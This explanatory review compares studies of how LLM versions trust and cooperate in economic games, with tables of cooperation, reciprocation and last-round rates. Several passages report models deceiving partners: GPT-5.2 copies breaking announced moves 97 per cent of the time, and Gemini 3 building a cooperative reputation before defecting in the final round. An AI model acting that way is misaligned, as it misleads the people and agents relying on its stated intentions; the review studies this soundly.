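Researchers can avoid the silent-partner problem by asking a model how much it expects a receiver to return. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, did this with 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They showed each model five past exchanges and asked what share of the money the next receiver would return. They then showed it five new exchanges, generated at the rate it had predicted, and asked again. After enough repetitions, the answers no longer depend on the original examples and settle around what the model expects by default. They ran 270 of these sequences of repeated questions for each model, starting from nine return rates between 10 and 90 per cent.

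GPT-4.1 came closest to predicting the share that human receivers return, which averages 37 per cent. xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast and OpenAI's newer GPT-5.2 both predicted a smaller share, and GPT-5.2's prediction was also lower than GPT-4.1's.

A small change in expectations can lead to a large change in the amount sent. If the sender expects the receiver to return a share r of the tripled money, sending x dollars earns 10 + x(3r − 1) on average. At r = 0.37, sending the full $10 earns $11.10, which is more than the sender would have by keeping it. At r = 0.30, sending it earns $9. A sender that cared only about average earnings in a single round would send $10 if r were above one third and nothing if r were below it. A fall from 0.60 to 0.40 wouldn't change its transfer. A model can therefore be consistent even if its stated expectations and the amounts it sends change by very different amounts.

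Models are not perfectly consistent, however. Yan and colleagues checked whether GPT-4.1's stated expectations predicted how much it returned when it played the receiver, and found that knowing them added little. Predictions based on those expectations had a correlation of 0.82 with its choices. Predictions that started from the human distribution did almost as well, also at 0.82 after rounding, and those that treated every return rate as equally likely reached 0.79.

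In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, to play various characters and forecast their own transfers. For most combinations of model and partner, the forecasts got worse as the horizon grew from one round to six. The models also exaggerated how much personality would matter. The share of the variation in dollars sent that they attributed to a character's open-mindedness was off by about 55 percentage points. A forecast is clearly no substitute for watching the model play, though newer models may forecast their own play more accurately than these older and fairly small ones.

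### Questionnaires, investments and persuasion

Psychologists often measure trust with questionnaires, which are easy to run on a new version of a model. *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, a 2026 conference paper by Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, tested whether a questionnaire agrees with less direct measures. The researchers paired GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 each with a copy of itself, and first tried to build trust between the two copies. In some conditions, the copies made small talk or were given a prewritten friendly conversation. In others, one copy's standing instructions described the other as, for example, a long-time collaborator.

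The researchers then measured trust with a questionnaire, investment games and a persuasion test. The questionnaire had 18 questions, originally for people in close relationships, about whether the other party was dependable and predictable and whether one could have faith in them. The investment games worked like the trust game, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. In the persuasion test, one copy argued against the other's answer to a contentious question, and the researchers recorded how often the answer changed. They used the same arguments in every condition, so any difference had to come from the trust-building.

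Trust-building made all three models easier to persuade, but its effects on the other measures were less consistent. Small talk greatly increased GPT-4o's stated trust in its partner but barely affected its investments. At higher stakes, some of the trust-building made DeepSeek-V3 invest less.

Buyl and colleagues compared 24 variants of trust-building and ranked them by how much they raised each measure. If all the measures captured the same thing, the rankings would agree. The rankings from the two persuasion tests agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.88. But the correlation between stated faith and investment was −0.12 with a $10 budget, −0.54 with $1,000 and −0.06 with $100,000. Buyl and colleagues conclude that asking models whether they trust each other may be deceptive.

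The evidence that the questionnaire scores and the investments don't rise together is stronger than the evidence that one falls as the other rises. All nine correlations between them were negative, but six were close to zero, and the clearly negative ones all involved the $1,000 budget. The scores are also changes from each model's normal answers, averaged over the three models. They show that a treatment can raise one measure without raising another, but not whether a model with a high questionnaire score invests less than a model with a low one, which someone comparing two versions would want to know.

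### A controlled change in training

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) come closer to comparing versions in *Social Priors*, because they made the versions themselves. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on sets of about 12,000 invented articles, reports and forum threads. In the "prosocial" set, people mostly use AI to help others. In the "antisocial" set, they mostly use it to exploit others. Both sets cover the same tasks and settings, and the training procedure was the same. If the copies behave differently, the documents are the likely cause, whereas two released versions of a commercial model may differ in many ways.

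The antisocial copies scored lower than the prosocial ones on a six-question scale of trust in people. As senders in the trust game, they also expected less money back from a stranger and sent less. But both kinds of copy sent strangers more than the original Qwen3-32B did, so the antisocial training increased transfers even though it produced a distrustful questionnaire score.

Copies that expected similar returns also sent different amounts. Kumar and colleagues gave the sender a record of ten earlier exchanges in which the receiver, a regular user of AI assistants, had treated other people well. In Li and colleagues' experiment, a sender could get such evidence only by risking money. After seeing the record, both the prosocial and the antisocial copies expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10. The prosocial copies sent about $8.60, but the antisocial copies sent only $3.70, even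 though they expected to earn more by sending everything.

The researchers then let a random device decide how much to return. The antisocial copies sent 8 cents to a person with a record of ten exploitative exchanges and $7.19 to a device with the same record. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as distrust of people specifically, and the difference is hard to explain otherwise. But the copies had no reason, based on the record, to expect a profit from the device either, so the $7.19 is not a clean measure of trust.

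When Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiments with OLMo-3.1-32B, another open model, the measures disagreed again, but in a different direction. The antisocial copies of OLMo sent strangers $1.10, less than the original model's $2.30 and the prosocial copies' $3.40, but they expected slightly more back than the prosocial copies did, $13.20 against $12.60. The experiments are good evidence that training documents can change how much a model trusts, but a researcher who used only one of the measures could have misjudged the size of the change, or even its direction.

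### Results for newer models

Few trust-game results exist for models released in 2026. Affonso's 25 models include some of these, and trust indices across the 25 range from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. *Interactive Benchmarks* (2026) reports a "Trust Game" tournament with GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-max and DeepSeek-v3.2, but its players choose between cooperating and defecting and are ranked by the points they earn, so the results can't be compared with the amounts sent in a standard trust game. Qwen3-max came first with 1.867 points a round, slightly ahead of tit-for-tat at 1.782.

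In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected trust ratings from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Five copies of a model played ten rounds of a game together, announcing their moves in advance but free to make different ones. After each round, every copy rated the others from 1 to 5. In one game, the diner's dilemma, a group splits a restaurant bill equally and each person is tempted to order the expensive meal. Claude's average rating in this game rose from 1.00 to 2.92 as its copies began to keep their word. GPT-5.2's stayed between 1.0 and 1.2, and its copies departed from their announced moves 97 per cent of the time.

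These ratings followed the partners' conduct, unlike the questionnaire answers in Buyl and colleagues' experiment. But they also depended heavily on the game. In a public goods game, Claude's average rating rose to 4.19. A comparison of two versions would therefore need ratings from the same games, preferably several.

Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, measured trust by how much a model pays to check its teammates. Three copies of the model play with a program whose reliability Chen controls. The four agents have to find a four-part password, and each knows only one part. An agent can spend a coin to verify another part or rely on the teammates that have endorsed it. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if no agent submits a password, the game eliminates one at random.

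Some models check a lot because they are cautious, so Chen first ran each model without memory of earlier games as a baseline. Chen then measured trust as how much less the model checked once it could remember that its teammate had always been right.

| Model | Checks per game without memory | Checks per game with memory and a reliable teammate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 | 1.33 | −73% |
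| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 | 2.20 | −58% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 | 0.42 | −85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 | 0.63 | −76% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.94 | 1.15 | −41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 | 5.69 | −8% |

The models rank differently on trust when their checks are compared with their own baselines. With a reliable teammate, GPT-5.4-mini made fewer checks than Claude Opus 4.6 and would rank as more trusting by raw count, but it had made few checks to begin with, and the teammate's good record changed its behaviour much less than Claude's. The drop in checks for Gemini 2.5 Flash was too small to distinguish from chance.

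When the scripted teammate failed in the first game and was reliable afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 still came to check less often than its baseline, at 2.11 times a game, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed at its baseline, at 2.76. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mainly checked the teammate that had failed, whereas the two Claude models checked the whole team. The amount sent to a single partner in a trust game could not have revealed this difference.

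With Chen's measure, an agent can learn from how a game ends even if it pays for no checks, which avoids a weakness in Li and colleagues' design. The samples are small, though, with only five runs per model for the reliable teammate. The choice of models also makes it hard to compare successive versions, because GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini differ in both generation and size tier, as do the two Gemini models. The weaker trust of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash may therefore have more to do with their size than their generation.

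## Cooperation across model generations and developers

To separate the effect of generation from the effect of size, researchers need to test several generations of one size tier under the same rules. Affonso's study comes closest because it covers three generations of small models from both OpenAI and Google. Its 25 models played 51,906 trials, each a complete game against one opponent, usually ten rounds long.

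The 16 mostly small models, which played one another, themselves and the fixed-strategy programs, had five trials for each combination of model, opponent and game. The nine larger models, which played only the programs, had one trial per combination. The reason was cost, since a trial with a larger model cost 10 to 30 times as much. The catalogue of models lists 47,969 trials for the first group and 3,937 for the second. (The methods section gives 54,560 for the first, which is more than the whole study contains and may be the number Affonso planned.)

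The cooperation rates combine results from ten games, although one figure labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. The games are four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, three public goods games, the diner's dilemma, a game about harvesting a shared resource, and a game about whether to visit a bar that may be crowded. The last two have no dominant selfish choice, because the best move depends on what the others do. In two of the prisoner's dilemmas, a lone defector gets 6 or 7 points, while two cooperators get 3 each, so two players who took turns exploiting each other would do at least as well as two who always cooperated. All the models faced the same ten games, so this doesn't favour any of them, but some choices counted as defection are not clearly uncooperative.

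### Results by family and size tier

| Family and tier | Cooperation rate, oldest version first | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% | Models and programs |
| OpenAI, Nano | GPT-4.1 Nano 15.1%, GPT-5 Nano 1.5% | Models and programs |
| OpenAI, larger | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% | Programs only |
| Google, Flash | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% | Models and programs |
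| Google, Pro | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% | Programs only |
| Anthropic, Haiku | Claude 4.5 39.8% | Models and programs |
| Anthropic, Sonnet | Claude 4.5 69.0%, Claude 4.6 70.9% | Programs only |
| Anthropic, Opus | Claude 4.5 70.4%, Claude 4.6 71.5% | Programs only |

The other developers' models fall in the middle or lower part of the range: Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash at 49.4 per cent, Mistral's Ministral 14B at 37.5, DeepSeek's R1 at 36.6 and V3 at 31.0, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B at 19.9. Reasoning mode made little difference to Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.

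OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative over three generations, while Google's became much more so. The larger models followed neither trend. GPT-5.3 cooperated less than half as often as GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.4 returned almost to the earlier level. Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated about 20 points less than Gemini 3 Pro, even though Affonso describes Google's cooperation as rising. Predictions based on the small models would have been wrong about both GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The figures for the larger models are less precise, because each is based on 56 to 90 trials of the cooperation games, compared with 262 to 616 for the others.

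Affonso attributes GPT-5.4's partial recovery to its size. Size could explain why it cooperates more than GPT-5 Mini, but not why it cooperates twice as much as GPT-5.3, another of OpenAI's larger models.

The study's most quoted result, a 33-fold fall in cooperation at OpenAI, compares GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Nano, which differ in both generation and tier. Within the Mini tier, cooperation fell eightfold. A company moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini would see the defection rate nearly double, from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent, not rise 33-fold as Affonso warns. That would still be a drastic change for a company that relied on the older model's cooperation.

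Other evidence also links model size to cooperation. The forum post *LLMs play prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament of about 10,000 games among more than 100 models, in which smaller models defected more than larger ones from the same series. The GPT-4.1 models Affonso tested fit this pattern, with cooperation rates of 15.1 per cent for Nano, 38.5 for Mini and 53.7 for the full model. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was also about 30 percentage points below those of the larger Claude models. But Gemini 3 Flash cooperated as much as Gemini 3 Pro, and in most comparisons between tiers the models also faced different opponents. In rounds after the first, Claude Opus 4.6's opponent had cooperated in the previous round 72 per cent of the time, compared with only 50 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5's. The models themselves caused some of this difference, since reciprocating opponents cooperate more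 with a cooperative player.

The four larger Claude models are within 2.5 points of one another. However, they cover only versions 4.5 to 4.6, while the OpenAI models run from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, so the study can't show whether Claude's cooperation would stay as stable over a longer period.

Affonso calls the developer the dominant predictor of cooperation. This fits the larger Claude models reasonably well, as they all cooperated more than any model from another developer. But the developer does little to predict cooperation among the other models. Cooperation rates range from 1.5 to 53.7 per cent for OpenAI's models and from 8.3 to 56.8 per cent for Google's. Affonso did not formally test the differences between developers because there are too few models from each.

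The models' written explanations of their reasoning show a similar pattern. Affonso sampled 41,520 passages, including some from the programs, and measured how similar their vocabulary was. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when a model's wording is closer to that of its developer's other models than to that of other developers' models. Claude models averaged 0.48 and OpenAI models −0.60. Claude models therefore have a recognisable vocabulary, although they are also closer together in version number than the OpenAI models are.

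All of these results come from one basic prompt. Affonso planned to vary the cover story, the stated goal and the model's assigned personality, but did not run those checks at scale.

### What changed in the models' responses

The reciprocation and forgiveness rates (how often a model cooperated right after its opponent cooperated or defected) help explain why the overall rates moved.

| Model | Reciprocation rate | Forgiveness rate |
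|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 62.9% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.3 | 34.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.0% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.7% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |

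OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini returned cooperation almost as often as GPT-4o Mini but forgave much less. GPT-5 Mini usually did not return cooperation at all. A company that paired GPT-4.1 Mini with reliable partners might hardly have noticed the drop in forgiveness, but it would have noticed the drop in returned cooperation with GPT-5 Mini.

Google's Flash models became more cooperative but less forgiving. Gemini 3 Flash cooperated in more than four fifths of rounds after an opponent cooperated, but in only about 1 in 300 after an opponent defected. The overall cooperation rate of 56.8 per cent does not show this difference. With a partner that sometimes defects by mistake, Gemini 3 Flash could do worse than the less cooperative Gemini 2.5 Flash.

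Affonso sorts the models into types according to these two rates. "Strict reciprocators", which include all six Claude entries, return cooperation more than 60 per cent of the time and forgive less than 10 per cent of the time. Affonso classes the three Gemini 3 models as "grudge-holders", defined by a forgiveness rate below 3 per cent. "Unconditional defectors", such as GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, rarely cooperate whatever the opponent does. Other models fall in between, except Llama 3.3 70B, which cooperated more often after a defection (22.2 per cent) than after cooperation (14.3 per cent). An opponent could exploit that pattern by defecting, and Affonso's data do not show what causes it.

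Strict reciprocators and grudge-holders differ only slightly. GPT-4.1 meets the definition of a grudge-holder, but the table lists it as a strict reciprocator. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got different labels even though they forgave similar shares of defections (5 of 181 and 9 of 222). The individual rates are therefore more informative than the labels.

### Cooperation in the last round

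Affonso distinguishes three patterns of play at the end of the game, and the table gives the cooperation rates for the models that illustrate them.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 64.8% | 56.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
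| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 12.8% | 5.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

"Terminal cooperators" still cooperate in more than half of the final rounds. "Strategic exploiters" cooperate more than 50 per cent of the time in round nine but less than 10 per cent in round ten. "Unconditional defectors" cooperate less than 20 per cent of the time throughout. Affonso associates strategic exploitation with Google's newest models, but GPT-4.1 shows a similar pattern, although its round-nine cooperation rate is just under the 50 per cent cut-off. Gemini 3.1 Pro also misses that cut-off, and its cooperation rate drops to zero in round ten.

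Gemini 3's pattern fits a selfish player who builds a reputation for cooperation, then stops cooperating in the last round. Affonso also reports that Gemini 3's written reasoning shifts from words such as "trust" and "reputation" to "defect" in round ten.

The Claude results are harder to interpret. Affonso suggests that these models treat cooperation as a "terminal value", something worth doing for its own sake, but acknowledges that the design cannot rule out that they are just not inclined to apply backward induction when deciding whether to cooperate.

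The conditional rates make the second explanation more plausible. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated only 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection, so it does not value cooperation unconditionally. Its play is close to tit-for-tat, and a tit-for-tat program also cooperates in the last round if its opponent cooperated in the one before. If Claude's opponents cooperated in 59 per cent of ninth rounds, its usual reciprocation and forgiveness rates would give a last-round rate of 0.59 × 92.8 + 0.41 × 4.5, or about 57 per cent, which is what Affonso observed. Claude could therefore have reached that figure by treating round ten like any other round.

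Claude Sonnet 4.5 complicates both explanations. Its cooperation rate fell by almost 29 percentage points between rounds nine and ten, so it seems to have taken the end of the game into account in many cases. It is also an exception to the claim in Affonso's abstract that Anthropic's frontier models cooperate 57 per cent of the time in the final round. Since Sonnet 4.5 could apparently work out what the last round meant, Sonnet 4.6 probably could too. But we cannot tell from Sonnet 4.6's moves whether it considered defecting and decided against it, or never considered it.

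Affonso also points to the models' stated reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per 1,000 words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano, and references to fairness continued into the last round. This fits the idea of a terminal value, but it would also fit a model that had learned to describe reciprocation in moral language, so the wording cannot show which explanation is correct.

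One possible explanation is that the models misread the payoffs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with a harmony game, in which cooperating earns more whatever the other player does. Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost every time. A model that only copied its partner would sometimes have defected, so these models seem to respond to payoffs. In the 20-round prisoner's dilemma, the same three models ranged from sustained cooperation to systematic defection in the last round, so the contrast Affonso found also appears with different prompts and opponents. The older Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o had played the last round much like the earlier ones.

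A more direct test would be to remove a model's reason to cooperate and check whether its behaviour changes. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes such an experiment, in which a model's choices affect the credits that models earn and whether another instance is discontinued. Claude Fable 5.1 behaved much the same whether or not its actions were public, and the researchers conclude that its cooperation was mostly not a means to an end. But when the models expected repeated evaluation, Fable favoured models that behaved like itself, which the researchers describe as a form of equilibrium play. The result gives some support to Affonso's reading, but it comes from a later Claude model and a different task.

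Cooperating in the last round protects a model's partner from exploitation but leaves the model itself more exposed. Affonso calls terminal-value cooperation robust to endgame exploitation, but this describes the partner's position, not the model's. In the standard game, if Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro cooperated until round nine and both then kept to their usual patterns, Gemini would earn 5 points in round ten and Claude none.

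### Trust, bargaining and competition

Affonso's trust index runs from 0 to 1 and draws on three games: the trust game, a ten-round version of it, and a game in which an employer sets a wage and a worker chooses how much effort to put in. The average is 0.57 for Anthropic's models, 0.44 for Google's and 0.40 for OpenAI's, the same order as for cooperation. But Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.59 for trust, even though it cooperated only 19.9 per cent of the time. The paper does not report the index for each version, so readers cannot tell from it whether trust rose or fell between generations.

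The models were more alike in games that require calculation or coordination. Scores ranged from 0.62 to 0.85 for coordination, from 0.54 to 0.90 for strategic depth, and from 0.28 to 0.38 for competitiveness. The strategic depth games include one in which players guess a fraction of the group's average guess, and the competitive games are three kinds of auction and a contest over several battlefields. Price had no detectable effect on these scores, although a trial with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 30 times as much as one with the cheapest models.

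Affonso contrasts this similarity with a 48-fold difference in cooperation. That figure exaggerates the gap because it compares only the highest and lowest cooperation rates, and the lowest is close to zero. A fairer comparison uses the same statistic for each kind of game. The coefficient of variation is about 0.5 for the 25 cooperation rates, compared with 0.06 for coordination and 0.11 for strategic depth. Cooperation still varies far more, but the difference between 0.54 and 0.90 in strategic depth is not negligible.

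The models' cooperation rates had no clear link to how much they demanded in bargaining. In one negotiation game, two players each demand a share of 100 tokens and get nothing if the demands add up to more than 100. When models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32 to 51 per cent of the total. Nearly all the models avoided risk, with 20 of the 25 scoring below 0.09 on an index of risk-taking.

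### Three versions of GPT-3.5

Researchers had found differences between versions well before the GPT-5 models. Phelps and Russell (2025), in *The machine psychology of cooperation*, compared the versions of GPT-3.5-turbo that OpenAI released in March, June and November 2023. Each played six rounds against four programs: one that always cooperated, one that always defected, and two forms of tit-for-tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. They gave the models cooperative, altruistic, competitive, selfish or neutral roles, and varied details such as capitalization and the labels and order of the options. They used the same 450 combinations with every version.

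The three versions did not cooperate equally, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The differences were clearest when the model was assigned a role. As an altruist, the November version cooperated at least 75 per cent of the time with every kind of partner, whereas the earlier versions cooperated much less with defectors. As a selfish player, the November version, unlike the earlier ones, did not respond significantly to its partner. With neutral prompts, all three versions responded to their partners in much the same way.

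The November version seems to have followed its assigned role more closely, without a similar change in how it responded to partners by default. As in Li and colleagues' trust games, testing only one role would have given a misleading picture of the update.

Among altruists, the odds of cooperating with a constant defector were 46 per cent of the odds of cooperating with a constant cooperator in March. That figure fell to 19 per cent in June and rose to 58 per cent in November. Phelps and Russell attribute the differences between versions mainly to the amount of training on human feedback, but this is an inference because they tested only the finished models.

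### Do developers have strategic fingerprints?

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) argue in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* that each developer's models have a persistent style of play, or "fingerprint". They ran seven tournaments, most of them with two language models and ten classic programs, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. After each phase, strategies that scored above average could gain copies, and those that scored below average could lose them.

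Players did not know when a match would end, because each round had a 10, 25 or 75 per cent chance of being the last, depending on the condition. The payoffs were the standard ones, so steadily cooperating with a grim-trigger opponent earns a higher expected total payoff than defecting when that chance is 10 or 25 per cent, but not when it is 75 per cent.

| Tournament | Google model | Its cooperation rate | OpenAI model | Its cooperation rate |
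|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% chance of ending | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63.1% | GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.9% |
| Newer models, 10% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.2% | GPT-4o Mini | 87.6% |
| Older models, 25% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 47.3% | GPT-3.5-turbo | 80.2% |
| Newer models, 25% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.8% | GPT-4o Mini | 87.1% |
| Newer models, 75% | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.2% | GPT-4o Mini | 95.7% |

When the game was very likely to end soon, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated more than ever and was eliminated by the third phase. Payne and Alloui-Cros therefore describe Google's models as ruthless and adaptable, and OpenAI's as trusting. This contrast rests on a single tournament in which GPT-4o Mini made only 194 decisions.

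The models also had to explain each move. In a sample of these explanations, Gemini mentioned the game's length more often than GPT-4o Mini. The coders found one case in the 75 per cent tournament in which Gemini discussed it and still cooperated, having miscalculated the average match length as four rounds instead of 1.33. The researchers take such mistakes as evidence that the written reasoning shapes the decision. This example fits that view well, but it is only one case.

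Payne and Alloui-Cros measured a model's fingerprint by calculating how often it cooperated after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the 10 per cent tournament, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 15.5 per cent of the time after an opponent had exploited it, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.4 per cent. A final tournament added Claude 3 Haiku and included only two programs. This change in opponents tripled GPT-4o Mini's figure to 47.3 per cent, while Gemini's rose to 9.1 per cent and Claude's was 62.6 per cent. GPT-4o Mini still cooperated more often than Gemini.

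Affonso's results show that the fingerprints do not last across generations. GPT-4o Mini was more forgiving than Gemini 2.5 Flash in that study too, but GPT-5 Mini was one of the least cooperative models, while Gemini 3 Flash was one of the more cooperative ones. Someone who had chosen an OpenAI model for its trusting style in 2025 would have got a model that behaved very differently by upgrading to GPT-5 Mini.

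The two studies also found very different cooperation rates for the same models. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 87.6 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent tournament and 50.3 per cent in Affonso's games. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 85.2 and 28.5 per cent. Affonso's players knew which round was the last and sometimes met opponents that always defected. Neither was true in the tournament, and either difference could reduce cooperation. Comparing an older version's rate from one study with a newer version's rate from the other could therefore suggest a large change even if both versions behaved the same way.

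### Strategies written in advance

In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found much less change between generations. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into programs, rather than choosing moves one at a time. Strategies that scored well were more likely to spread through a simulated population of 12 agents, until one of the three attitudes had taken over.

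Zúñiga Bolívar compared the results with those that Willis and colleagues published for older models. With equal numbers of each attitude at the start, no random errors and the basic prompt, the cooperative attitude took over in 49 per cent of runs for both Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 53 per cent for both GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 Mini. Aggressive strategies won in 14 per cent of runs for GPT-4o but only 2 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

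This does not contradict the fall in cooperation among OpenAI's small models. The researchers told each model which attitude to adopt, so the results show which of its strategies succeeded, not which attitude it would have chosen. The results also depended on the starting population and the prompt. When aggressive agents made up two-thirds of the starting population, they took over less often with GPT-5.4 Mini than with GPT-4o under the basic prompt (22 per cent against 66). When the prompt described a real-world situation such as a trade negotiation, they took over more often with the newer model (46 per cent against 35).

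### The newest models with results

Affonso's comparisons end with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6. A few later models appear in other studies, but not in the same games as their predecessors. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20, alongside Claude Haiku 4.5 and a Qwen model, in a collective-risk dilemma, where a group risks losing its money if members contribute too little. It included only one model from each developer, so it cannot show a change between versions. Claude Fable 5.1 is the only model of the Claude 5 generation with published results on cooperation, which come from the task about credits and discontinued instances.

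As of early December 2026, there appear to be no published results from these games for GPT-6 or Gemini 4 models. Older results are a poor guide to how these models would play, because even GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differed by 25 points.

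## How to calculate whether two versions differ

Two models can have different cooperation rates even if they would behave the same way in the same situation. One may have met more cooperative opponents, or the difference may be due to chance. Affonso's study includes enough detail to estimate how large these effects are, and the estimates change how much confidence several of its comparisons deserve.

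### Unequal opponents

After round one, a model's cooperation rate depends on how it responds to each of its opponent's moves and on how often it sees them:

cooperation rate = q × P(C|C) + (1 − q) × P(C|D)

P(C|C) is the reciprocation rate, P(C|D) is the forgiveness rate, and q is the share of rounds that follow an opponent's cooperation.

We calculated q from the number of rounds Affonso gives for each conditional rate. It is 0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2,382 of 4,752 rounds) and 0.72 for Claude Opus 4.6 (469 of 648). The reciprocation rate is 68.5 per cent for Haiku and 92.8 per cent for Opus, and the forgiveness rate is 5.1 per cent for Haiku and 4.5 per cent for Opus. The table shows the cooperation rates after round one, calculated from these figures.

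| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model with its own q | 36.9% | 68.4% | 31.5 points |
| Both with q = 0.50 | 36.9% | 48.8% | 11.9 points |
| Both with q = 0.72 | 51.0% | 68.4% | 17.4 points |

The gap of about 32 points shrinks to between 12 and 17 when both models' results are weighted to the same mix of moves. Demographers use the same method, direct standardisation, to compare death rates in populations with different age structures.

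GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano give a different result. GPT-4o Mini reciprocated 67.2 per cent of the time and forgave 18.3 per cent of the time, with a q of 0.56. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1 and 1.0 per cent, with a q of 0.31. The gap in cooperation after round one is about 45 points. If both models are given GPT-5 Nano's q, about 32 points remain, and if both are given GPT-4o Mini's, about 44 remain. No plausible mix of opponents could explain this difference, because GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperates whatever its opponent does.

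### What the adjustment gets wrong

A cooperative model leads its opponents to cooperate, so q depends partly on the model's own behaviour. Equalising q therefore removes part of the difference the researcher wants to measure.

Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro show how misleading this can be. Both played only the fixed programs, and q was 0.67 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.52 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Equalising q would cut the gap after round one from about 20 points to between 9 and 11. But the programs followed the same rules for both models, so most of the difference in q must come from how the models played.

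The mathematics of repeated games shows the size of this feedback. A reactive player responds only to the opponent's last move. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) describes such players by their reciprocity and forgiveness, with tit-for-tat and always defect as special cases. When two reactive players meet, a formula in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory* (2024) gives each player's long-run cooperation rate. If r and f are the model's reciprocation and forgiveness rates, and R and F are the opponent's, the model's rate is

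(f + (r − f) × F) ÷ (1 − (r − f) × (R − F)).

Suppose the opponent always returns cooperation and forgives 30 per cent of defections. An old version that returns cooperation 90 per cent of the time and forgives 10 per cent of defections cooperates in 0.34/0.44, or 77 per cent, of rounds. A new version that returns cooperation only 70 per cent of the time, with the same forgiveness, cooperates in 0.28/0.58, or 48 per cent. The 20-point fall in reciprocation lowers cooperation by 29 points because the opponent also cooperates less, in 64 per cent of rounds instead of 84. Equalising the opponent's cooperation rate, q, would leave a gap of only 13 to 17 points, even though the new version caused the whole 29-point fall.

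The raw gap is therefore the better measure when both versions faced the same opponents, and the adjusted gap is a useful check when they did not. Haiku and Opus faced different opponents, since Haiku also played other models. But their adjusted gap of 12 to 17 points is probably too small, because Haiku's lower cooperation must have made its opponents cooperate less. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro responded to their opponents roughly as Haiku did, and when they played only programs, q was 0.66 and 0.52. If Haiku's q against programs fell in that range, the gap would be about 22 to 30 points.

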